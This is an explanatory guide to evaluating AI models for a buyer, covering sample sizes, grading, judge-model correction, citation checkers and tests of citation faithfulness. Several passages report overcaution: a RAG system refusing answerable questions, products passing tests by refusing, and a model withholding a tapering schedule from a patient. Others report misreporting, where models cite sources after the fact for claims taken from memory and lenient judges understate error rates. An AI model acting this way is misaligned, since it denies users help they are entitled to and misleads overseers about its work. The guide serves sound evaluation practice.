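The usual formula for a margin of error works badly here. For 3 errors in 200 questions it gives 1.5% plus or minus 1.7 points, so the interval starts below zero. For no errors it gives a margin of zero, as if the product were perfect. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites a position paper in which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warn against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points. An exact calculation is just as easy in Excel, where BETA.INV(0.95, errors + 1, questions − errors) gives the one-sided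 95% upper bound on the error rate.

The interval also depends on which kind of accuracy the buyer wants to estimate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. Accuracy on all similar questions is more uncertain, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Buyers nearly always need this broader measure, since customers won't ask the exact test questions.

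### Allowing a few errors

An insurer that wants an error rate below 1% might demand 299 answers without an error, the smallest test that can rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence. But this test would often reject good products. A product with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time.

Factories have long dealt with the same problem when they accept or reject deliveries based on a sample. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* defines a plan by how many items to check and how many defects to allow before rejecting the delivery. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the formula for the chance that a delivery passes, meaning that the sample contains no more than the allowed number of defects.

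Each plan below passes a product with a 1% error rate no more than 5% of the time, so all five protect the buyer about equally.

| Questions | Errors allowed | Chance that a product with a 0.5% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% |
| 773 | 3 | 46% |
| 1,312 | 7 | 66% |
| 1,950 | 12 | about 81% |
| 2,550 | 17 | about 90% |

Being fair to a good vendor therefore takes more than eight times as many questions. Most buyers can't test that many for a 1% limit, so a higher limit, such as 4%, is often a sensible compromise. The buyer can also accept more risk. According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the customary risks are 5% for rejecting a good delivery and 10% for accepting a bad one. With a 10% risk of accepting a product at the 1% limit, 230 clean answers are enough, instead of 299.

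Allowing errors without enlarging the sample weakens the test. In NIST's example, a plan that checks 52 items and allows up to three defects has a 74% chance of accepting a delivery with 5% defects and a 22% chance of accepting one with 10%. A vendor's short trial with "a small number of errors permitted" may be similarly weak.

The insurer should fix both numbers before it sees any answers. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away an error that would have failed its favourite. IMDA gives the same advice but lets the buyer adjust the pass mark afterwards with proper justification, such as a new safeguard that makes an error less harmful. It also suggests separate rules for severe harms. Litmus, the Singapore government's testing service, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, but a single dangerous failure still requires an investigation.

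### Comparing two vendors

Choosing between two products usually takes a bigger test than checking one against a limit, because chance affects both scores. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions. When every answer is simply right or wrong and the two products answer different questions, it comes to:

questions for each product = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

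Here *a* and *b* are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good products to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For error rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives about 1,140 questions for each product. With only 200 questions, those rates would produce about 4 and 8 errors, a difference that chance can easily create or hide.

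The buyer can use fewer questions by giving both products the same ones. Some questions are hard for everyone, and an error that both products make doesn't show which is better. Suppose half of the better product's errors fall on questions that the other product also gets wrong. The buyer then needs about 780 questions. On average, both products would fail the same 8 or so questions, the better one alone would fail another 8, and the worse one alone would fail 23, so the buyer would compare 8 with 23. If the worse product failed every question that the better one failed, fewer than 400 questions would be enough. If their errors hardly overlapped, using the same questions would not reduce the number needed.

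The buyer doesn't know the overlap beforehand, but can estimate it from a pilot of 50 to 100 questions if the products make enough errors. With error rates of 2% and 4%, a pilot that small might find no shared errors, so it is safer to plan for a modest saving. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these calculations and allows for the overlap.

### Repeated and related questions

The calculations so far assume independent answers, and the easiest way to break that assumption is to ask the same question several times. Suppose the insurer asks 30 questions ten times each and gets 300 correct answers. If the assistant tends to get a given question either always right or always wrong, the insurer has learned little more than it would have from 30 answers. The upper bound on the error rate is then close to 10%, rather than the 1% that 3/*n* gives for 300 answers.

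Running each question more than once still helps find answers that vary. A customer might get the right answer on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday, and a single run would miss that problem about half the time. Resaro listed running each question only once as a limitation of its Singapore Airlines test. Miller recommends averaging the scores from each question's runs, then calculating the uncertainty from those averages.

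Related questions cause a milder form of the same problem. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the proper margin of error was about three times as wide as the simple formula gave, so the questions contained about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Because rewordings of one question are also related, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all the paraphrases of a question as one unit. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) gives a similar warning about asking several questions about one patient.

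The insurer should therefore count how many separate situations it has tested. Ten questions about one policy document might all fail because the assistant can't find that document. Similar questions in a random sample are less of a worry than copies the tester adds, because the sample reflects how often customers ask them.

### A plan for 300 questions

At 20 minutes per answer, checking 300 answers takes about 100 hours, which many buyers could afford for an important purchase. The insurer could divide them like this:

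- 200 questions drawn at random from the record, to estimate the everyday error rate.
- 50 more drawn at random from the high-risk group.
- 25 questions whose answers are missing from the documents.
- 25 questions with a false premise.

The insurer asks each question once and sets its rules in advance. For the 200 everyday questions, it could allow up to three errors. A product with a 4% error rate would then have only a 4% chance of passing.

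| True error rate | Chance of passing (at most 3 errors in 200) |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% |
| 1% | 86% |
| 2% | 43% |
| 4% | 4% |

The insurer can stop at the fourth error, so testing a bad product takes little time. A product that gets 10% of answers wrong would typically fail after about 40 questions. If the insurer used all 300 questions for the random sample, it could allow six errors with about the same protection against a product with a 4% error rate, and a product with a 1% error rate would pass 97% of the time. But it would learn much less about high-risk questions, missing answers and false premises, so splitting the questions is probably better for a product that talks to customers.

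If 10% of everyday questions are high-risk, the random sample will contain about 20 of them, bringing the high-risk total to about 70. A clean result on those 70 would give an upper bound of about 4%. The two groups of 25 are much weaker evidence, since a clean result on either leaves an upper bound of about 11%. They can reveal that a product often invents answers or accepts false premises, but they can't show that it rarely does.

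This test can refute a claim that a product is "hallucination-free". It can also catch a product that is wrong one time in 25, and the wrong answers will show the insurer what kinds of mistake to expect. It can't confirm an error rate below 1%, because even 200 correct answers out of 200 would leave an upper bound of 1.5%. Grading mistakes would add uncertainty, and an update after purchase could make the results out of date.

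The test is also too small to distinguish between two good vendors. With 200 everyday questions each, the insurer could reliably tell a 2% error rate from one of about 8%, but not from 4%. If two finalists make two and five errors on the same 200 questions, the insurer should treat them as tied and choose between them on other grounds, such as price or how easily staff can check the answers.

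## Grading the answers

The insurer now has 300 answers and has to decide which are wrong. Its rule allows three errors in the 200 everyday answers, so one disputed answer could decide whether the product passes. The insurer should write its grading rules, with examples, before anyone reads an answer.

### Marking each statement

An answer often mixes true and false statements, so the grader splits it up and checks each statement against the company's documents. Suppose a customer reports a burst pipe in the kitchen and asks about making a claim, and the assistant's answer contains four statements.

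| Statement | What the documents say | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Your policy covers burst pipes. | It does | Correct |
| You pay the first $350. | The customer pays the first $500 | Wrong |
| You must report the damage within 30 days (citing section 9). | Section 9 is about complaints, and no document sets a time limit | Unsupported |
| I can't tell whether your cabinets are covered. | Section 6 covers them | Refused |

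The insurer counts an answer as one error if any statement in it is wrong or unsupported, so this answer is one error in the 200, although it has two faults. The marks for each statement are still worth keeping because they show the vendor what to fix.

Unsupported statements are the easiest to miss. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a summary of sworn testimony that valued a life insurance policy at $10 million. The cited passage gave the amount but did not identify it as life insurance. A grader who only searched the passage for "$10 million" would have passed the statement.

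The grader then rates the severity of each error. Medical studies often use the World Health Organization's classes, which run from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. The insurer needs only three levels: minor if the customer is inconvenienced, moderate if the customer loses money that the insurer can easily refund, and severe if the customer loses cover or does something dangerous. In the example, the wrong amount is moderate. The invented deadline is severe, because a customer who found the damage late might give up a valid claim.

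Graders will disagree about severity, and the rule for settling disagreements can change the result a lot. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) kept the more severe of two doctors' labels. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) counted harm as severe only if all three of its doctors said so. If two graders each call four errors severe and agree on two of them, the first rule gives six severe errors and the second gives two. Requiring agreement makes sense in a study that compares many models, because it keeps one harsh grader from driving the results. The insurer will have to pay for mistakes, so it should probably keep the more severe label.

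### Two graders who don't know the vendor

A grader who knows which product produced an answer may favour the one the company already likes. Someone other than the grader should remove product names and logos and, if there are several products, shuffle their answers together. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), the graders saw only the question and the answer, not the verdict of the AI model that had already graded the answer.

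Two people should mark the answers separately and then compare their marks. The percentage of answers on which they agree can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose each grader finds four errors in 200 answers, but only two of these are the same. They agree on 98% of all the answers, but on only two of the six that either of them marked as errors. The product passes if the insurer counts only the two shared errors and fails if it counts all six.

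Cohen's kappa is a better measure because it allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who each flagged 2% of answers at random would agree about 96% of the time. In the example, kappa is therefore only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The insurer should report the kappa calculated before the graders discussed their differences.

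When graders disagree, each points to the sentence in the documents that they relied on. This resolves many cases, and someone who knows the policies well can decide the rest. Sometimes the question itself is flawed. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test of short factual questions on which a third person's answers differed from the agreed ones 5.6% of the time. About half of those differences came from mistakes by that person or the grader, and the rest from ambiguous questions or conflicting sources. If 3% of the insurer's 200 questions had wrong reference answers, a perfect product would appear to make six errors and fail. The graders should therefore recheck the reference answer whenever they mark a product wrong.

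Having a second person grade the answers adds 100 hours to the 100 that the insurer has already planned. The insurer can save time by giving the second person every answer that the first marked as an error, mixed with a random sample of the others. The second person should not know which are which.

### Errors and refusals side by side

A product can keep its error rate low by refusing to answer. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested question-answering systems on 245 Korean policy reports, using 90 questions that could be answered from the reports and 10 that could not. A simple RAG system correctly refused all 10 unanswerable questions but also refused 18 of the 90 answerable ones, a failure that a test of only unanswerable questions would have missed.

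Scoring only correct answers penalises a product that declines to answer when it is unsure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its models on SimpleQA. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined the other 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

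Many replies fall between an answer and a refusal. Khoeurn and colleagues' own five-agent AI system did not cleanly refuse any of the 10 unanswerable questions. It hedged instead, with replies that noted the missing evidence but still offered related information. "I can't find your flood terms, but most policies cover the garden" is a hedge of this kind. The grader should record the hedge and then mark the claim about the garden like any other statement, in this case as unsupported.

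The insurer can put all of this in one table. These are invented results for two products.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 everyday questions: correct | 140 | 186 |
| Wrong or unsupported | 2 | 7 |
| Refused | 58 | 7 |
| 25 questions with no answer in the documents: properly refused | 25 | 15 |

Product A stays within the insurer's limit of three errors and Product B doesn't, but Product A sends 51 more customers to the call centre. At $6 a call, that adds $306, so Product A saves money only if each of Product B's five extra errors costs more than about $61. A wrong answer about whether a house is insured could easily cost that much, but one about opening hours won't. The insurer should also set a limit on refusals before the test, for example 10% of the everyday questions, so that a vendor can't pass by making its product refuse too often.

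### What an answer leaves out

The answer about the burst pipe also left out the policy's requirement that customers keep the broken pipe for inspection, a fault the marks don't reflect.

Williams (2026), who works at a New York appellate court, explains in *From Process to Evidence* why a reviewer would probably miss this. The paper separates errors of commission, which are in the text, from errors of omission, which are not. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but nothing in a draft brief shows that it left out a controlling decision, so the lawyer can only find the omission by doing the research again.

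The insurer can't afford to do that for all 300 questions, but it could for the 50 high-risk ones. A claims handler answers each of them from the documents and lists the facts a complete answer must contain. The handler has to do this before seeing the assistant's answers, since someone who has just read a fluent answer will probably list the same facts. The graders then mark each fact as present, partly present or missing. Farzi and colleagues use the same three marks in their prototype, but an AI model writes their list of facts and could miss some.

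Omissions may be the larger problem. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four medical RAG tools on cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The true share of omissions may be a bit lower, because the grading software often counted advice as missing when it was implied but not stated. The insurer can avoid this overcounting by listing only what the customer needs to be told.

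Graders also disagree more about omissions. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two doctors reviewed 250 possible omissions that software had found in AI-written clinical summaries. At least one doctor considered 141 of them meaningful, but the two agreed that an omission was meaningful in only 71 cases.

The wording of grading rules can hide omissions completely. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains medical questions for which caution could do harm. In one, a patient with ten days of a sedative left, and no doctor willing to prescribe more, asks how to reduce the dose safely. One model correctly warned that stopping suddenly is dangerous but would not give a schedule. It gave one when the question appeared to come from a psychiatrist.

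An AI evaluator following a more detailed procedure than the study's scoring rules found a harmful omission in 551 answers. Another AI model, using the study's rules, found none in 477 of them. Two doctors who applied the same rules agreed with that model about as often as they agreed with each other, so the missed omissions were mainly due to the rules, which gave a low harm score to any refusal that referred the patient to useful help. Gringras chose questions likely to cause this conflict, so the numbers don't apply to ordinary use. The insurer can check its own rules for a similar flaw by using them to score a few answers from which it has deliberately removed an important fact.

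### How often, how badly and how detectably a tool fails

Williams argues that lawyers need to know how often an AI tool fails, how severe the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them before they do harm. Existing studies of legal AI measure only how often tools fail, and their methods make the results hard to compare.

A buyer can measure how often its own staff catch wrong answers. The insurer could give 40 graded answers, ten of them known to be wrong, to the employees who will use the assistant, with the usual time to check them. If the product is wrong 4% of the time and staff catch three-quarters of the errors, 1% of answers reach customers with an error. A product that is wrong only 2% of the time would do worse if staff caught just a quarter of its errors, because 1.5% of answers would reach customers with an error.

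Williams also read the rules and guidance on AI that apply in New York's courts and found that they repeatedly call for evidence that does not exist. Under a model rule that judges can adopt, anyone who files a document should understand the "capabilities and limitations" of the AI tools they used. Training materials tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate, but the state bar association acknowledges that independent benchmarks are not available. One report tells legal aid organisations to measure their own error rates, although they have little time or money to do so.

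According to Williams, institutions fill this gap with procedures such as training, checklists and mandatory review. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case, a law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed invented material. The policy did not specify how much checking that tool needed for that task.

Williams argues that statistical methods do not work for generated documents because each one is unique. That is a good reason not to vouch for a particular brief based on average accuracy. But an insurer that answers thousands of similar questions can use a random sample to estimate how often its answers are wrong.

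### When an AI model does the grading

Vendors often test thousands of answers, which is too many for people to grade, so they use a judge model. Its mistakes change the error rate that they report. The size of the change depends on its sensitivity, which is the share of real errors it catches, and its specificity, which is the share of sound answers it passes. A buyer who knows both can correct the rate:

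true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for judge models. Their version measures accuracy instead of errors, so sensitivity and specificity swap meanings.

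Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and a product gets 40 of 1,000 answers wrong. The judge flags 32 of the 40 wrong answers and mistakenly flags 48 of the 960 correct ones. It flags 80 in total, or 8%, which is twice the true error rate. The formula corrects this to (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 4%.

Suppose the vendor instead uses a lenient judge, with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 1. The judge flags 20 of the same 40 wrong answers and none of the sound ones, so the vendor reports 2%. The formula again gives 4%, because 0.02 ÷ 0.50 = 0.04. The vendor can truthfully say that every error its judge flagged was real, but its reported error rate is half the true rate.

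#### The hand-graded calibration set

To measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people grade a set of answers that the judge has also graded. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), for example, software extracted 264 citations from 50 court judgments, and an automatic filter looked for false ones. People found 31 false citations. The filter caught 29 of them and also flagged 7 sound ones, so its sensitivity was 94% and its specificity 97%. Even if the software had made no errors, a filter like this would flag about 3% of its citations.

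Judge models vary too much in accuracy for a buyer to rely on someone else's figures. In *Abstention is not Refusal*, the judge agreed with people 89% of the time on whether the model had declined to answer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites a study in which the accuracy of judge models ranged from little better than chance to about 80%.

The calibration set is itself a sample, so it adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which in terms of errors is:

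variance = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *e*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m* + *e*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*k*] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *e* is the corrected error rate and *f* is the share of *n* answers that the judge flagged. The judge's specificity *c* is estimated from *m* answers graded by hand as sound, and its sensitivity *s* from *k* answers graded as wrong. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

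Suppose the judge that flagged 8% of answers graded 2,000 in total, and the calibration set has 100 sound answers and 100 wrong ones. The corrected rate is 4%, plus or minus 5.7 points, which is almost useless. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Because 96% of the answers are sound, a small error in the false alarm rate has a large effect. With 1,000 sound answers in the calibration set, the margin falls to 2.4 points. But people who graded 1,100 random answers themselves, the same number as in that larger calibration set, would get a margin of about 1.2 points.

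Lee and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none did better than using the human labels directly. Better judges and easier tasks can reverse this result, as one judge did on another benchmark.

The insurer can get more from a judge by using it to help choose which answers people grade. If the judge flags 160 of 2,000 answers, people grade all 160 and a random 300 of those it passed. The margin of error is then about 1.3 points, compared with 1.8 points if people graded 460 answers at random. A lenient judge won't make the product look much better, because the errors it misses will turn up in the random sample.

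#### Why one correction may not fit two products

A judge can be better at spotting one product's errors than another's. Suppose two products are each wrong 4% of the time, and the judge catches 80% of the first product's errors but only 50% of the second's, perhaps because the second's answers are more persuasive. The judge's specificity is 0.95 for both. If the insurer uses the first product's calibration for both, the second product's corrected error rate is 2.4%, and it wrongly appears better.

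Fiedler found a much worse case when comparing two models on biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used one calibration set for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

The correction made things worse because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This number was about 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error by about 11. A different method, using calibration data from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, three times the real gap.

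Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately for each model and reporting how much the results differ, but this does not guarantee a fair comparison. On mathematics questions, the judge seemed to treat two almost equal models similarly, yet the shared correction produced a false gap of 9 points between them. If a vendor uses a judge model to claim that its product beats a rival, the buyer should ask for hand-graded answers from both products.

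### AI tools that check citations

Law firms can also use AI to check citations. To test this, Liu and colleagues, the Princeton researchers who measured how often chatbots invent cases, built a set of 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them, such as invented cases, altered quotations and false accounts of what a court held. The other 300 were AI-written summaries of court rulings. The researchers ran several systems on 390 of the excerpts.

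An agent based on GPT-5 found the most errors, and Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) running Opus 4.8 raised the fewest false alarms. Recall is the share of errors a system found, and precision is the share of its flags that were real errors. F1 combines the two into one score.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
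| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Flags to check for every 100 errors in the text | 207 | 83 |
| Errors missed for every 100 in the text | 16 | 37 |

If each flag takes ten minutes to check, a reviewer would spend about 34 hours on the GPT-5 agent's flags and 14 hours on Claude Code's. Claude Code has the higher F1 score, but F1 weights false alarms and missed errors equally. A firm that fears court sanctions might well pay for the extra 20 hours to catch another 21 errors.

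In practice, reviewers would have to check more flags to find each real error, because real filings contain far fewer errors than the test did. If errors were ten times rarer and the false alarms stayed the same, a reviewer would check about 15 of the GPT-5 agent's flags to find one real error, and about four of Claude Code's. Both models now have stronger successors, which would probably do better, but rarer errors mean more checking per real error with any tool that raises false alarms.

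The systems were best at catching the errors that people also find easily. The GPT-5 agent caught every invented case, 83% of the false accounts of a ruling, and 53% of the wrong page numbers. Claude Code caught 66% of the false accounts and 4% of the wrong page numbers. Official page numbers are often available only in paid databases, which the systems could not search.

Missing data also caused false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that were missing from the free database CourtListener. The GPT-5 agent flagged 25% of them as errors, Claude Code 11% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 66%. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) therefore warns that the share of citations missing from a database cannot serve as a hallucination rate. If a vendor quotes such a figure, a buyer should ask which database the vendor used and how many genuine cases it lacks.

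## Testing claims of traceability

A citation checker looks for bad sources, but vendors often promise something broader. Accuris, for example, advertises its assistant's responses as "fully traceable". "Traceable" can mean at least five things, and a product may pass a test of one but fail a test of another. The insurer can run all five tests on its 200 everyday answers. Suppose those answers contain 900 statements and 600 citations to its policy documents, and the tests produce these invented results.

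| What "traceable" might mean | Test | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| The link opens | Open every link | 570 of 600 (95%) |
| The source supports the statement | Read the cited passage | 510 of 600 (85%) |
| Every statement has a source | Count the statements that carry a citation | 720 of 900 (80%) |
| The system used the source | Change a fact in the source and ask again | 14 of 100 citations failed |
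| The vendor can reconstruct the answer | Ask for the full record of past answers | 12 of 20 (60%) |

One citation can cover two or three sentences, which is how 600 citations can cover 720 statements.

### Links that open

A script can open 600 links in minutes, but a person should check a few dozen. Each link should lead to the cited section, because a customer who lands on the front page of a 60-page policy still has to find the passage. LexisNexis's "linked" citations would pass this test almost by design.

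The insurer should find out why the other 30 links fail. A link may fail because somebody moved the document, which is a maintenance problem for the vendor, or because the document never existed, which means the citation was fabricated.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) makes the same distinction for web links. When a link failed, the researchers looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A saved copy showed that the page had once existed, and they counted the link as invented if there was none. Because the archive is incomplete, this method will sometimes count a real page as invented.

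One study checked the links that ten AI systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave when answering 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% had apparently never existed. Two of the ten were deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. Such nonexistent links made up 10.7% of the two agents' combined links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. However, nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%. The rate for OpenAI's agent was only 3.5%, lower than the average for ordinary search. The agents' higher combined rate therefore reflects Google's product more than research agents in general.

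The share of dead links also varied by subject. In a second test, on questions from 32 academic fields, 4.0% of the links Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in mathematics were dead, compared with 17.4% in healthcare, so a buyer should test links in its own field.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a link-checking tool so that they could replace bad links before finishing an answer. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because websites block automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead, so the true rates after correction were probably one or two points higher. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links it had rejected, and 7.5% of the model's final links were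 still dead.

All of these models have newer successors, which may invent fewer links. The lesson about the tool should stay relevant for longer, because the tool is only 83 lines of code, and a vendor whose product still has 5% dead links has skipped an easy check.

### Sources that support the statement

To test citation support, a grader compares the cited passage with the statement. A citation that covers several statements should pass only if it supports all of them. In the example, 570 links open and 510 of those support their statements, so 60 of the working citations, about one in ten, are misgrounded.

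Checking 600 citations at three minutes each takes 30 hours. Checking a random sample of 200 would take 10 hours and give a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The true margin is a bit wider because citations in the same answer tend to share faults.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the accounting and consulting firm PwC had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked, and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the cited page supported the statement in only 39% to 77% of cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini did worst.

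The researchers also varied the limit on searches and other tool calls for two of the models. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though over 92% of the links still worked. An agent advertised as consulting many sources may therefore support a smaller share of its statements than one that consults fewer.

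The support figures are probably a little low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which the model may not have meant it to cover. An AI judge did the grading, and people checked only 50 to 100 of its decisions. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap this wide.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a study of biomedical research agents, found the same pattern with a smaller gap. Of the 4,863 citations it examined, only about 35 (0.7%) had invented identifiers, but 15.9% of the citations that did exist did not support the claim. An audit that checked only whether the citations existed would therefore have rated them as excellent.

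### Statements without a source

Coverage is the share of statements needing a citation that have one. Graders first have to decide which statements those are. For example, "You pay the first $500" needs a citation, but "I'm sorry to hear about your kitchen" does not.

A product can score well on coverage and still give no citation for the answer to the user's question. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how long a character called Gabby spends in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citations, two for the word "novel" and three for the title, but none for "three months". The insurer should therefore also count how many answers have a supporting citation for the sentence that answers the question.

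Buyers need to read the measures together because a vendor can improve one by worsening another. A product that cited only the easiest statements would have excellent support and poor coverage. In the example, 80% of statements carry a citation and 85% of citations are sound. If sound citations cover as many statements each as unsound ones, about 612 of the 900 statements (68%) have a source that supports them, well short of "every response".

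### Whether the system used the source

A citation can fully support a statement even though the system never used the source to write it. The model may generate the statement from its training and then attach a passage that seems to match. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and they call a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and helped to produce it. For instance, a model can name Berlin as the capital of Germany from its training alone. If it cites a document that says so, nobody can tell from the answer whether the document made any difference.

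This becomes a problem when the source changes, even if the statement was true and the source confirmed it before. Suppose the insurer raises the amount that customers pay towards a claim from $500 to $600 and updates its policy. An assistant that reads the policy will give the new amount, but one that relies on memory may still give $500 and cite the new policy as its source.

The insurer can rehearse such a change before it buys:

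1. Pick 100 supported citations at random from those that involve a specific fact, such as an amount, a date or a time limit.
2. Make a copy of the documents and change each of those facts to a believable false one, wherever it appears.
3. Ask each question again, once with the altered copy and once with the unchanged documents. Start a new conversation each time.
4. Sort the answers from the altered copy into those that give the new fact, those that give the old fact and still cite the passage, and the rest.

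Suppose that of 100 answers, 80 give the new fact, 14 give the old fact and cite the passage, and 6 do neither. In those 14, the assistant says $500 and cites a passage that now gives $600. The figure can't have come from the passage, so the assistant attached the citation afterwards. The 95% interval for this 14% rate is about 8% to 22%.

The rerun on unchanged documents is the control. It measures how often answers change for reasons unrelated to the edits, since AI systems do not always give the same answer twice and the vendor may have updated the product since the first run. If the assistant repeats its original fact and citation in 96 of the 100 control reruns, about 4 answers in 100 change without any edit, so the insurer should not read much into the 6 that gave neither fact. If only 60 control reruns matched, the insurer would need to find out why before trusting any of the results.

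Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show how a test can mislead without a control. They copied a few words from a model's answer into another passage to see whether the model would then cite that passage. In one version, they used passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited the altered passages in 79% to 90% of cases, but it cited the same passages every time without the added words, so the high rate is not evidence that the copied words caused the citations.

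#### Mistakes to avoid when changing the facts

The control can't show whether the old fact has survived somewhere. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran a similar test, replacing dates and numbers in the passages a model had read. At first they overlooked the titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text, and a model that answered 2016 might have read the heading. When they corrected this, the measured rate at which one model answered from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2%. The insurer should search the altered copy for the old fact, including headings, summaries and duplicate files. It should also ask the vendor to switch off any feature that reuses stored answers.

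The false fact has to be believable. Ignoring an absurd date is reasonable, so a test that uses one makes the product look worse than it is. One model stuck to the old date in 4.6% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years.

Some models flag the edit. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model in the study, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), gave the false date but warned that it looked wrong. The insurer should count these as answers that used the source, though many buyers would welcome the warning.

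Altering a fact in a passage is a better test than removing the passage. If the passage is removed, the assistant may legitimately find the same fact in another document, and the insurer will learn little. Abbas and colleagues found that the effect of removing a passage did little to distinguish answers drawn from memory from answers drawn from the documents.

Removal tests also depend on how the tester defines a change. Faizan and Alharthi removed each of ten retrieved passages in turn and compared the wording of the answers. In one example, the citations passed an ordinary check, yet one cited passage had little influence and seven uncited ones counted as influential. This result is less serious than it sounds, because they set the threshold separately for each question so that about half the passages would count as influential. They also counted rewording as influence, even if the facts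 stayed the same. The insurer should compare the facts in the answers instead of the wording.

### How common unfaithful citations are

The most frequently quoted figure, 57%, comes from a test by Wallat and colleagues of Command R+, a large model that Cohere designed for RAG. After the model answered a question, they added a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different document and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, they took this as a sign that it was matching words rather than using the document's content. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document, and 57% of the time when it was a relevant one that the model had not cited before.

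The 57% is therefore the rate at which one model failed a test designed to mislead it. It does not mean that 57% of citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful, although the paper's summary could easily be read that way.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, with four-word phrases. In one example, they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

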